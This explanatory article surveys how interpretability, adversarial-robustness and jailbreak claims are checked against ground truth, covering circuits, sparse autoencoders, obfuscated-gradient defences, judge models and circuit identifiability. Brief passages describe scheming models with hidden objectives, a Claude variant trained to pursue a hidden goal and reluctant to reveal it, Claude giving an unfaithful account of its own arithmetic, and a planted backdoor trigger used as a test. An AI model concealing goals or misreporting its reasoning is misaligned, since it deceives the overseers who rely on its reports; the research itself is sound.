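# Ground truth and the checking of interpretability and alignment claims

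## What is ground truth, and which claims about AI models have it?

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the method being tested. In remote sensing, it means the measurements surveyors take at the site a satellite image shows. In machine learning, it usually means the labels on test data. For example, if a person has labeled a photograph "cat", anyone can check whether an image classifier labels it correctly.

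For many claims about AI models, nobody has the ground truth. Most of these claims come from interpretability and alignment research. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Alignment research aims to make a model's goals and conduct match what its developers intend, and to establish whether they do. As Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. There is no blueprint to compare with an account of the model's workings, so researchers rely on proxy measures, which are quantities they score in place of the ones they cannot measure.

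### Agreed, cheap and close

A measure can have three merits, and it may have some without the others. It is agreed on if people who disagree about much else accept it as the way to settle the question. It is accessible if an outsider can compute it without much money or the developer's help. It is close to the claim if the claim is unlikely to be false when the score is good.

Test accuracy in image classification is easy to measure, and researchers agree on how to measure it, largely because the field designed its evaluations that way. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes this design, known as the common task framework, in which competitors share a training dataset and a metric, impartial third parties keep a secret set of test examples, and a public leaderboard shows the scores. The paper also reports that some communities that adopted the framework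 went on to optimise one accuracy figure and neglected other properties that matter scientifically or ethically.

Research on adversarial robustness, which deals with classifiers under deliberate attack, offers a recent case of an agreed measure that left something out. Papers in this field usually report a defended model's accuracy on ordinary images and under a standard attack, but rarely how much the defence reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, a single researcher, Bunzel (2026), calculated that loss for 186 defended models from published figures. The largest group was 98 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their accuracy on ordinary images averaged 12.01 percentage points below that of the best undefended model, and 7.59 points below that of undefended models of the same or a similar design.

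### Inside a transformer

Claims about a network's workings need some vocabulary. The transformer is the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position in the row it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The network consists of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: each head gives the available positions a weight and brings back a weighted average of what they hold. A second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. If h stands for the residual stream, a layer computes

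h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. At each position, the model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. On the input "xacx", an MLP first writes a 1 at each position that holds an x and a 0 at the others. An attention head in the next layer then attends equally to all positions so far and averages their 1s and 0s, which gives one half at the last position. The 1s, the 0s and the one half are activations, the numbers a network computes from a particular input on the way to its output, whereas the network's weights stay the same for every input.

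The designers of that small model gave every number in it a clear meaning, but in a trained model a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are variables they think the network represents, usually as directions in its activations (fixed proportions of activity across many neurons). In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When the researchers subtracted that feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

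That subtraction is an intervention: researchers replace or change some internal activations and observe how the output changes. The literature also calls it patching, or ablation where the aim is to remove something. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

effect = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with the activations of S replaced),

where f is the model and M is some score of its output, such as how strongly it favours the right word. In another of Anthropic's examples the prompt asks for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" features changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step. Tools that read or change activations in this way are white-box tools. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs.

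A circuit is the part of a network that someone claims carries out a given behaviour. Researchers draw it as a diagram in which the nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features and the arrows show information passing between them.

Finding features by hand is slow, and many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for it. This is a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. To take an invented example, the activations at the word "Dallas" might come out as 3 times a "city" direction plus 2 times a "Texas" direction, with thousands of other directions at zero. In symbols the activation vector h is approximately Dz, where D is the dictionary and z holds the mostly zero amounts. The standard training procedure minimises

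‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using too much of the dictionary, with λ setting the balance. A person or another model then names the directions based on the texts that activate them most. The formula does not include the variables the network uses, so a low value is a proxy for having found them.

### A ladder of claims

Claims about AI models differ in how much of the correct answer is already known. A classifier's accuracy is a simple case because the test labels existed before the model did. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.50% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and checking that figure means running the model and counting its correct labels. Accuracy is an agreed measure that is easy to compute, and it directly measures what is being claimed about performance on this test set.

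The next case is robust accuracy, or accuracy under attack, which is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under the worst change the rules allow. A common rule lets an attacker shift each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists scores 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% under this rule against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. We still know the correct labels but not the worst permitted change, so a score from any particular attack is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

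Claims that a circuit computes a particular function are of a different sort. The best-known example concerns induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern. Given the sequence ABCAB, a model should predict C. Barez and colleagues describe how a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs does this. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position that records a preceding B, which is the position of C, and predicts C. Ablation supports this account, since removing such heads damages the model's ability to learn from its context. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

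For claims about circuits, researchers score the effects of interventions. They remove the circuit and check whether the behaviour fails, or disable everything else and check whether the behaviour survives. These scores are exact, and anyone with the weights can recompute them. But they test the claim less directly than accuracy does, because an attention head can be necessary for a behaviour without computing the function ascribed to it. The work can also be slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits its method found took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words. Outsiders cannot intervene on a model whose weights are private.

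The hardest claim to check is "this model has no hidden objective". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The UK's AI Security Institute explains that the direct test would be to put an advanced model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, which nobody can do safely. Researchers instead use honesty evaluations, experiments on weaker models and white-box probes, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the model in question.

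Bowkis and colleagues call that judgement a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that lacks clear criteria of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. The second condition is needed because people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though no one could write down full criteria for doing so. It is harder to show that experts systematically misjudge alignment evidence, and the institute's argument rests partly on analogy with past scientific errors such as the long belief in a luminiferous aether. There is much less controversy about whether the available measures are proxies. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study that worked on ten alignment failures with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools, lists among its limitations that such evaluations are "only proxies for deployment misalignment".

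Researchers can create an exception on purpose. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which was to please the biased automatic graders used in training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when questioned, but researchers using white-box methods found features connected with it. Because they had put the goal there themselves, they could tell whether a finding was correct.

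### Two ground truths for an explanation

The correct explanation of a model's answer could mean either what determines the label in the world or what the model uses to reach its answer, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*.

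The starting point is FunnyBirds, an existing dataset of computer-drawn birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and each of the 50 classes has its own combination of these parts. Suppose two classes differ in both beak and tail, and a classifier has learned to tell them apart by the tail alone. An explanation that mentions the beak is then wrong about the classifier, even though the birds' beaks do differ. From here on, the ground truth for an explanation is what the model actually uses.

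With drawn birds, researchers can measure how much a part matters to the model by erasing it, filling the gap with the background behind it, and recording how far the model's score for the class falls. With an ordinary photograph, they would have to guess what was behind the part, and the edited picture might be unlike any the model was trained on. FunnyBirds avoids this second problem by including birds with missing parts in its training images.

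Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers, and scored nine widely used explanation methods. On their similarity scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the highest score for silhouettes was 0.380. Scores for time series ranged from 0.007 to 0.522. One method came close to perfect agreement, at 0.980, but only on a simple table with three input variables. The time-series classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63. This does not invalidate the test, since a poor classifier also relies on some parts of its input more than others.

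This ground truth has limits. If a model can recognise a bird equally well by its beak or by its tail, erasing either one changes nothing, and the formula assigns both an importance of zero. The method also identifies only which parts of the input matter, whereas a claim about a circuit describes what the network does with them. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all, since the same circuit can be described at several levels of abstraction. That is a reason to expect more than one right answer, but a useful test still has to reject the wrong ones.

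### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and warn that researchers often conflate the two.

When asked how it calculated 36 + 59 = 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. Claude's explanation is plausible and arithmetically correct, but it does not describe what happened. However, the tracing method is also an interpretability tool, and its developers say it captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts. Using such a tool to judge an explanation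 raises the problem of the experimenter's regress, in which researchers judge a result by the instrument that produced it, but judge the instrument by whether it gives the right result.

The addition example also shows why a correct answer to the task cannot be used to check explanations of the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same point about systems that explain their answers to questions about images, since a model may reach the right conclusion by a different route from the sound argument a person would give. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human ratings of an explanation's quality from tests of faithfulness, because people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude comparison with reference explanations written by people, because these reflect what the model should do.

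An explanation can also be useful without showing how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how it decides. In court, a judge could do harm by mistaking a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

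Newer tools, such as natural language autoencoders, have the same weakness. These autoencoders describe a model's internal activations in ordinary sentences, for instance that the model is deciding to soften bad news. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls that description highly plausible but possibly unfaithful. It also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so none matches the model exactly, and the practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

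Measuring the degree also requires proxies, which rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods, including SAEs, for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three standards.

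In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. These percentages are approximate, since the model's classifications agreed with the researchers' own reading in 88% of a small sample. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods, 44.1% said that one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

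## How does a crisp measure expose wrong claims about robustness?

Robust accuracy has an exact definition, but for most networks nobody can compute it exactly. Take a classifier f and n test images, where yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ. Let Δ be the set of permitted changes, such as the usual shifts of up to 8/255 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy is then

R = (1/n) Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

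The term 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier labels the changed image correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the value for the worst permitted change, and there are too many changes to try them all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large network.

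An attack is a procedure that picks one permitted change aᵢ for each image. The accuracy that remains is

A = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ + aᵢ) = yᵢ], and A ≥ R,

since the minimum over all permitted changes cannot exceed the result for one of them. This is why the score under any one attack is only an upper bound. If designers claim that their classifier keeps 50% accuracy and someone finds an attack that leaves it with 10%, the claim is false. If a hundred attacks all leave it at 50%, the next one might still bring it down to 10%.

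A refutation is easy to check. The attack produces a set of altered images, and regardless of how the critic found them, anyone with the model can confirm that no colour value changed by more than the allowed amount, run the classifier and count the wrong labels.

Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that, for some images, no permitted change alters the label. One small network on the public RobustBench leaderboard has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under attack, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 points. But this network labels only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, the largest loss among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared. For most networks, the provable figure is far below the accuracy measured under attack, and Croce and colleagues rank models by upper bounds alone.

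### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defence held up against attackers with full access to the model. The researchers left out two defences that came with proofs and one that claimed security only against attackers without such access. They tested all nine defences under the rules each paper had set. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

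The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value in an image to increase the classifier's error the most. The usual attack takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times while staying within the limit. A defence obfuscates gradients if it makes them useless for this search without removing the changes that would fool the classifier.

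One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny shift in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find a change that fools the classifier. The designers reported that the classifier kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack they had devised for the encoding. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the label but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. The original figure implied that about 5,000 of the 10,000 test images were safe from every permitted change, but the new attack found a change that fooled the classifier on each of them.

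The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

the average over training images of max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y),

with an attack standing in for the maximum. They reported 80% for the combination. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the designers' attack and then measured 30% with their own. The original experiment was therefore repeatable, and repeating it would never have revealed the mistake, which lay in treating accuracy under one attack as accuracy under all of them.

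Other defences failed for different reasons. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Averaging the gradient over random choices was enough to defeat it, although its designers had dismissed an attack that accounted for many random choices as "computationally impossible". PixelDefend used a second network to redraw each image as a more typical one. This process was so long that the gradient vanished before it reached the input. The table gives the reported and measured accuracies for the defences where the two are easiest to compare.

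| Defence | Images | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

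Of the remaining methods that relied on obfuscated gradients, one that randomly switched off neurons fell to 0% accuracy under attack. Another, a detector of attacked images that its designers did not intend as a defence, fell to 5%. The attack that only partly succeeded was the one on Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10.

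Two defences held up under attack. Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when used alone, compared with 30% when combined with thermometer encoding. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the combined model had trained against a weak attack and had not adapted to a strong one. A related method, cascade adversarial training, kept 15% accuracy with perturbations limited to about half the usual size. Its designers had claimed only 16%, because they had already tested it with a strong attack.

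### Checks that need no outside authority

Someone who measures 50% robust accuracy cannot look up the true value, but a faulty test often produces results that contradict each other. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, most of which follow from the definition of robust accuracy. For example, robust accuracy is the worst-case accuracy over a set of permitted changes, so adding changes to the set cannot raise it, and a competent attack should do at least as well with the larger set.

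An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a cat with a dog, and no classifier will still label it "cat", so accuracy should fall to zero. If it stops at 20%, the attack is failing for some reason other than the classifier's robustness. Accuracy should also fall as the limit rises, because the attacker can change the image more.

Comparing attacks can also suggest that a robustness claim is wrong. An attacker who sees the whole model can do everything that an attacker without access can do, so attacks that ignore the model's internals should not do better. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this check in its designers' own results, with 80% accuracy under their full-access attack but 67% on images prepared against a different model. A single large step along the gradient should also not beat many small ones. If trying 100,000 or more random changes finds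 one that fools the classifier, a gradient-based search should have found one too.

The designers of a defence can run all these checks themselves. A failed check shows that the test is faulty, even if nobody knows the true robust accuracy. A test that passes them all may still be faulty, and Athalye and colleagues say that their signs may not catch every case. Madry and colleagues ran all of these checks on adversarial training before publishing.

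### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to put all models through the same strong test first. That test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence. Two follow gradients and adjust their steps automatically, a third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the last, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs.

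Each attack is run on the images where the previous ones failed, which gives a tighter bound than averaging the attacks or picking the best one. If one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another on images 4 to 7, each alone leaves an accuracy of 60%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image, so together they leave 30%.

The organisers run the evaluation themselves, and a separate column records any lower figure that someone else obtains. To enter, a model must have usable gradients, give the same answer every time it sees the same image, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues exclude models that don't meet these conditions because no standard attack tests them reliably, so the measure is clear partly because it leaves out models that are hard to test. They acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the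 leaderboard.

AutoAttack can also be too weak. One defence published in 2020 had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Most of the drop in the last stage came from Square Attack, which does not use gradients, and that is one of the warning signs from 2018. Running Square Attack 30 times with different random starts lowered the figure to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points.

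Software errors in an attack can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. The same attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such errors cannot make a robust classifier look weak, provided that someone checks the changed images against the limit.

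In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list had an accuracy of 93.68% on ordinary images and 73.71% under attack (its robust accuracy). Bartoldson and colleagues published the model in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. An undefended network on the same list has an accuracy of 94.78% on ordinary images and 0% under attack.

Bunzel lists the model with 75.28% as the most robust because that comparison uses AutoAttack scores, but the model is now second. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added component, MeanSparse, which appeared to raise robust accuracy by about one and a half points. A further attack, which used an approximate gradient as in 2018, reduced the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened when the designers added MeanSparse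 to another network, which had originally scored 71.07%. With MeanSparse, it scored 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the further attack.

The leaderboard also shows which claims lasted. Madry and colleagues' model scored 47% in 2018 and now scores 44.04%. Four other published defences score less than 2%, one of them exactly zero. The best score rose to 66.56% in 2021 and 73.71% in 2024, mostly through improvements to adversarial training. The newest models on the list date from 2024, so the lack of a higher score since then could reflect either the difficulty of the problem or declining interest in it.

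### What the limit leaves out

A shift of 8/255 is a convenient limit because it is easy to state and should leave the correct label unchanged, but it does not describe what real attackers do. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the limit is too generous. They trained a simple detector to recognise attacked images by their frequency patterns. AutoAttack fooled their undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on every image, but the best version of the detector that used only the images as input caught every attacked image. Two older attacks that make smaller changes also fooled the classifier every time, and the same detector missed 53% and 43% of the images they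 altered. In a real system with such a detector, these older attacks would be a greater concern than the leaderboard's attack. However, none of the attacks were designed to evade the detector, and Athalye and colleagues require a defence to be tested against attackers who know about it.

Other critics think the limit is too strict, since attackers can also change an image's colours or put a sticker on an object. Both objections are about how well the measure reflects security. Neither gives a reason to doubt that thermometer encoding failed, because its designers had made a claim about this limit, and a narrow claim can be shown to be wrong even if it doesn't address the most important question. Athalye and colleagues ask for claims of this sort, which state an accuracy, a limit and what the attacker knows.

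### Language models lost the measure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field gave up this advantage when it turned to large language models. Carlini, who worked on the 2018 study, is a co-author. Much of the newer research concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should prevent. According to the paper, such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, which were never solved.

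The first difficulty is defining "harmful". An attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a classifier that answers "dog" is wrong. No comparable fact settles whether a paragraph is harmful, and developers, researchers and users may disagree. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the requests were about political activities. They found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The creators of the set had reported a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

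Attacks on language models also have no natural limit. Attacks on image classifiers need one because changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog changes the right answer. A language model should never give certain answers, whatever the input, so researchers usually let the attacker enter any text. But some of these inputs reveal nothing about robustness, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just supplied. Rando and colleagues see no agreed rule for excluding them.

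Research on training data has also lost clear definitions. Unlearning once meant making a model indistinguishable from one never trained on a particular record, but now it often means removing a whole topic, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Tests of whether a model was trained on a given text are less clearly defined now too, since a model may have learned the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and encyclopedia articles.

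The problems are harder to solve partly because automatic search works less well. For image classifiers, gradients lead to strong attacks without human help. Gradients are harder to use on text because it consists of separate words, and "harm" has no formula from which to compute one. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which people still found worse failures than automated methods did. A search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier would be. Defences are also harder to build, because proofs and principled training methods need a precise statement of what the model must withstand.

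An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so any failure shows that the test is faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this check doesn't work for language models. Automated attacks on them fail quite often even without a limit, and the failure could come from the model's safeguards or from a weak search.

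### When the judge is another model

Evaluation is the third difficulty. Reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide which ones are harmful. Rando and colleagues call this circular, because researchers give the judge an undefined concept and then treat its verdicts as the definition. A judge can also favour defences that work much like it does, since a filter of that kind will score very well even if both miss the same harmful answers.

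Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge distorts comparisons. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. If the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed (α = 0.5), and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and mistakes 16% of failures for successes, so the measured success rate is 0.46. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes, so the measured rate is 0.60. The second system looks less safe, although only the judge's mistakes differ.

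These mistakes matter more than a weak attack on an image classifier, which can only overstate the classifier's robust accuracy. A judge can make a language model look either safer or less safe than it is, so the measured attack success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true rate, and a reported success may not disprove a claim of robustness. People can still read an individual answer, and a clearly harmful one shows that a safeguard failed. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such examples as useful evidence but criticize comparisons of rates.

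Even with a perfect judge, a success rate depends on what is counted. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 0.89 for one method and 0.31 for another. The first method drew 392 answers to each request and selected the most promising one for judgement, while the second drew only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. With an image classifier, extra attempts bring the bound closer to one fixed number. A language model's answers vary at random, so drawing more of them changes the quantity being measured from the chance that the first answer is harmful to the chance that at least one is.

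*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against more than 6,600 answers that people had labelled on a five-point scale. The answers came from four open models under several attacks. In a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, many judges did little better than guessing. One scored 45% on one model's answers to plain requests and 58% on another's. Agreement among judges did not help much, since on some topics they were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

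The near-chance figures probably overstate how bad judges are in general. To save effort, people labelled only answers that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the many obvious refusals that a judge would get right. But success rates count these flagged answers, so the study still gives good reason to distrust those rates. The human labels also depend on the study's definition of harmful, which covered any answer in which the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

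Results are also hard to reproduce when a company can change the model behind its public interface without announcing it, or add filters that outsiders cannot see. If an attack stops working, researchers may not know whether the model has become more robust or a filter now blocks that input. The defences on RobustBench do not change after publication, which is why someone was able to retest MeanSparse and lower its score.

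### Other views, and a return to simpler questions

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument, including that the field is finally studying the right problem. On this view, small changes to pixels were an artificial exercise, and researchers could have defined equally artificial exercises for language models but preferred to study real attacks. This reply fairly describes what the old measure left out, but it does not explain how anyone would tell whether work on the real problem was succeeding.

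Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classification, because a classifier must output "cat" for cats and for nothing else, whereas a language model only has to avoid some outputs altogether. Some researchers have therefore looked for directions in a model's activations that indicate forbidden content. Rando and colleagues answer that the same information can take many forms, and that similar detectors for adversarial images seemed to work until someone designed attacks against the detectors.

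Companies may not need complete robustness if several layers of filters and monitoring make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but note that their complexity and secrecy make independent testing harder. The most direct objection to the paper's title is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may generally be true. Their claim is about the worst case, where most models still produce harmful content under some attack, and they doubt that present evaluations can track progress there. "Not making any progress" is therefore stronger than their argument supports, because reducing ordinary failures is some progress, even if nobody can say how much.

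They recommend that papers state their purpose. Showing that a deployed system can cause serious harm is worthwhile even without a formal definition of harm. Research that aims at scientific understanding should study precise sub-problems, as the work on pixel changes did.

Schwinn and colleagues had suggested examples of such sub-problems. One is to test for a single kind of output, such as slurs, that a program can detect far more reliably than "harm". Another is to score an attack by a number computed directly from the model, such as the probability it assigns to a fixed target text, so that no judge is needed. They also want researchers to favour open models that others can rerun, and to build common leaderboards.

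Their most interesting example is a model trained to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Anyone can see whether the key appears in the output. Because the researchers planted the hidden input, they know that a successful attack exists, so a search that finds no attack has failed and isn't evidence of robustness. This restores the check that unlimited attacks used to provide.

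Simpler questions have drawbacks, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss at length. Real attacks have to get past filters, monitoring and other parts of a system that a single-model test ignores. People, not automated tests, discovered that small changes of wording could defeat the safeguards of most leading models of the time. New applications will bring threats that nobody has defined yet. Models may also improve so quickly that results on small open ones are soon out of date.

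*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some idea of how much coverage is lost when a test keeps only the requests that judges assess most accurately. It narrowed 100 harmful requests to the 41 on which judges did best. Average accuracy on these rose to only 70%, partly because the requests had been selected for accuracy.

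## Why can a wrong explanation of a network pass the tests in use?

Researchers test an explanation of a network by checking whether it agrees with the network on a set of inputs and interventions. A wrong explanation can pass because several explanations that contradict each other may agree with the network on every test. It can also pass because the method used to find it produces equally convincing explanations for networks that have learned nothing.

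When contradictory explanations fit equally well, the problem is identifiability. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can single out the values of its parameters. For example, if measurements depend only on the sum of two unknown quantities, no amount of data will reveal either one separately. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extended the term to neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria in use. They knew of no work on circuits that stated as an assumption that only one explanation exists, but many papers write of "the circuit" for a task as though there could be only one.

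### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained very small MLPs on logic functions such as XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer can check every possible circuit. Explaining the network means identifying which logic gates it uses, such as AND or OR, and which neurons compute them.

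One way to find an explanation is to look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. The usual score for a circuit is its error, the share of inputs on which the circuit running alone disagrees with the whole network:

circuit error = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ 1[S(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)].

Here S(xᵢ) is the circuit's output on input xᵢ, g(xᵢ) is the network's output, and n is the number of inputs. The researchers then assign each neuron in the circuit a logic gate and a cut-off that turns the neuron's activation into 0 or 1. The interpretation is consistent if these 0s and 1s always match what the gates would compute.

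The other way is to begin with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. The usual score for this is interchange accuracy. Researchers run the network on a source input s and record the neurons that supposedly hold a variable. They then run it on a base input b, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. With N possible inputs, the score is

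interchange accuracy = (1/N²) Σ over b and s of 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap].

XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs to check. Suppose the algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", and outputs 1 when both statements are true. Both are true on the input 01, but the second is false on 11, so copying the second statement's value from the run on 11 into the run on 01 changes the algorithm's output from 1 to 0. If the explanation is right, copying the matching neuron's activation should change the network's output in the same way.

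The example network contained 85 circuits with zero error. Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. When the researchers started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms fit, so the test did not show which one the network used or where it was located.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Longer training did little to reduce the number of explanations. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic function had several. Networks that learned several functions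 at once had fewer, which suggests that a busier network allows fewer alternative explanations. The decline levelled off after four functions.

### How contradictory accounts both score perfectly

A circuit from another of the XOR networks shows how this happens. It has two first-layer neurons, P and Q. P's activation is highest on the input 00, lower on 01 and 10, and lowest on 11. With a cut-off of −0.003, P counts as "on" for every input except 11, so it seems to compute "not both". With a cut-off of 0.321, it is on only for 00, so it seems to compute "neither". Q follows the same pattern with different cut-offs.

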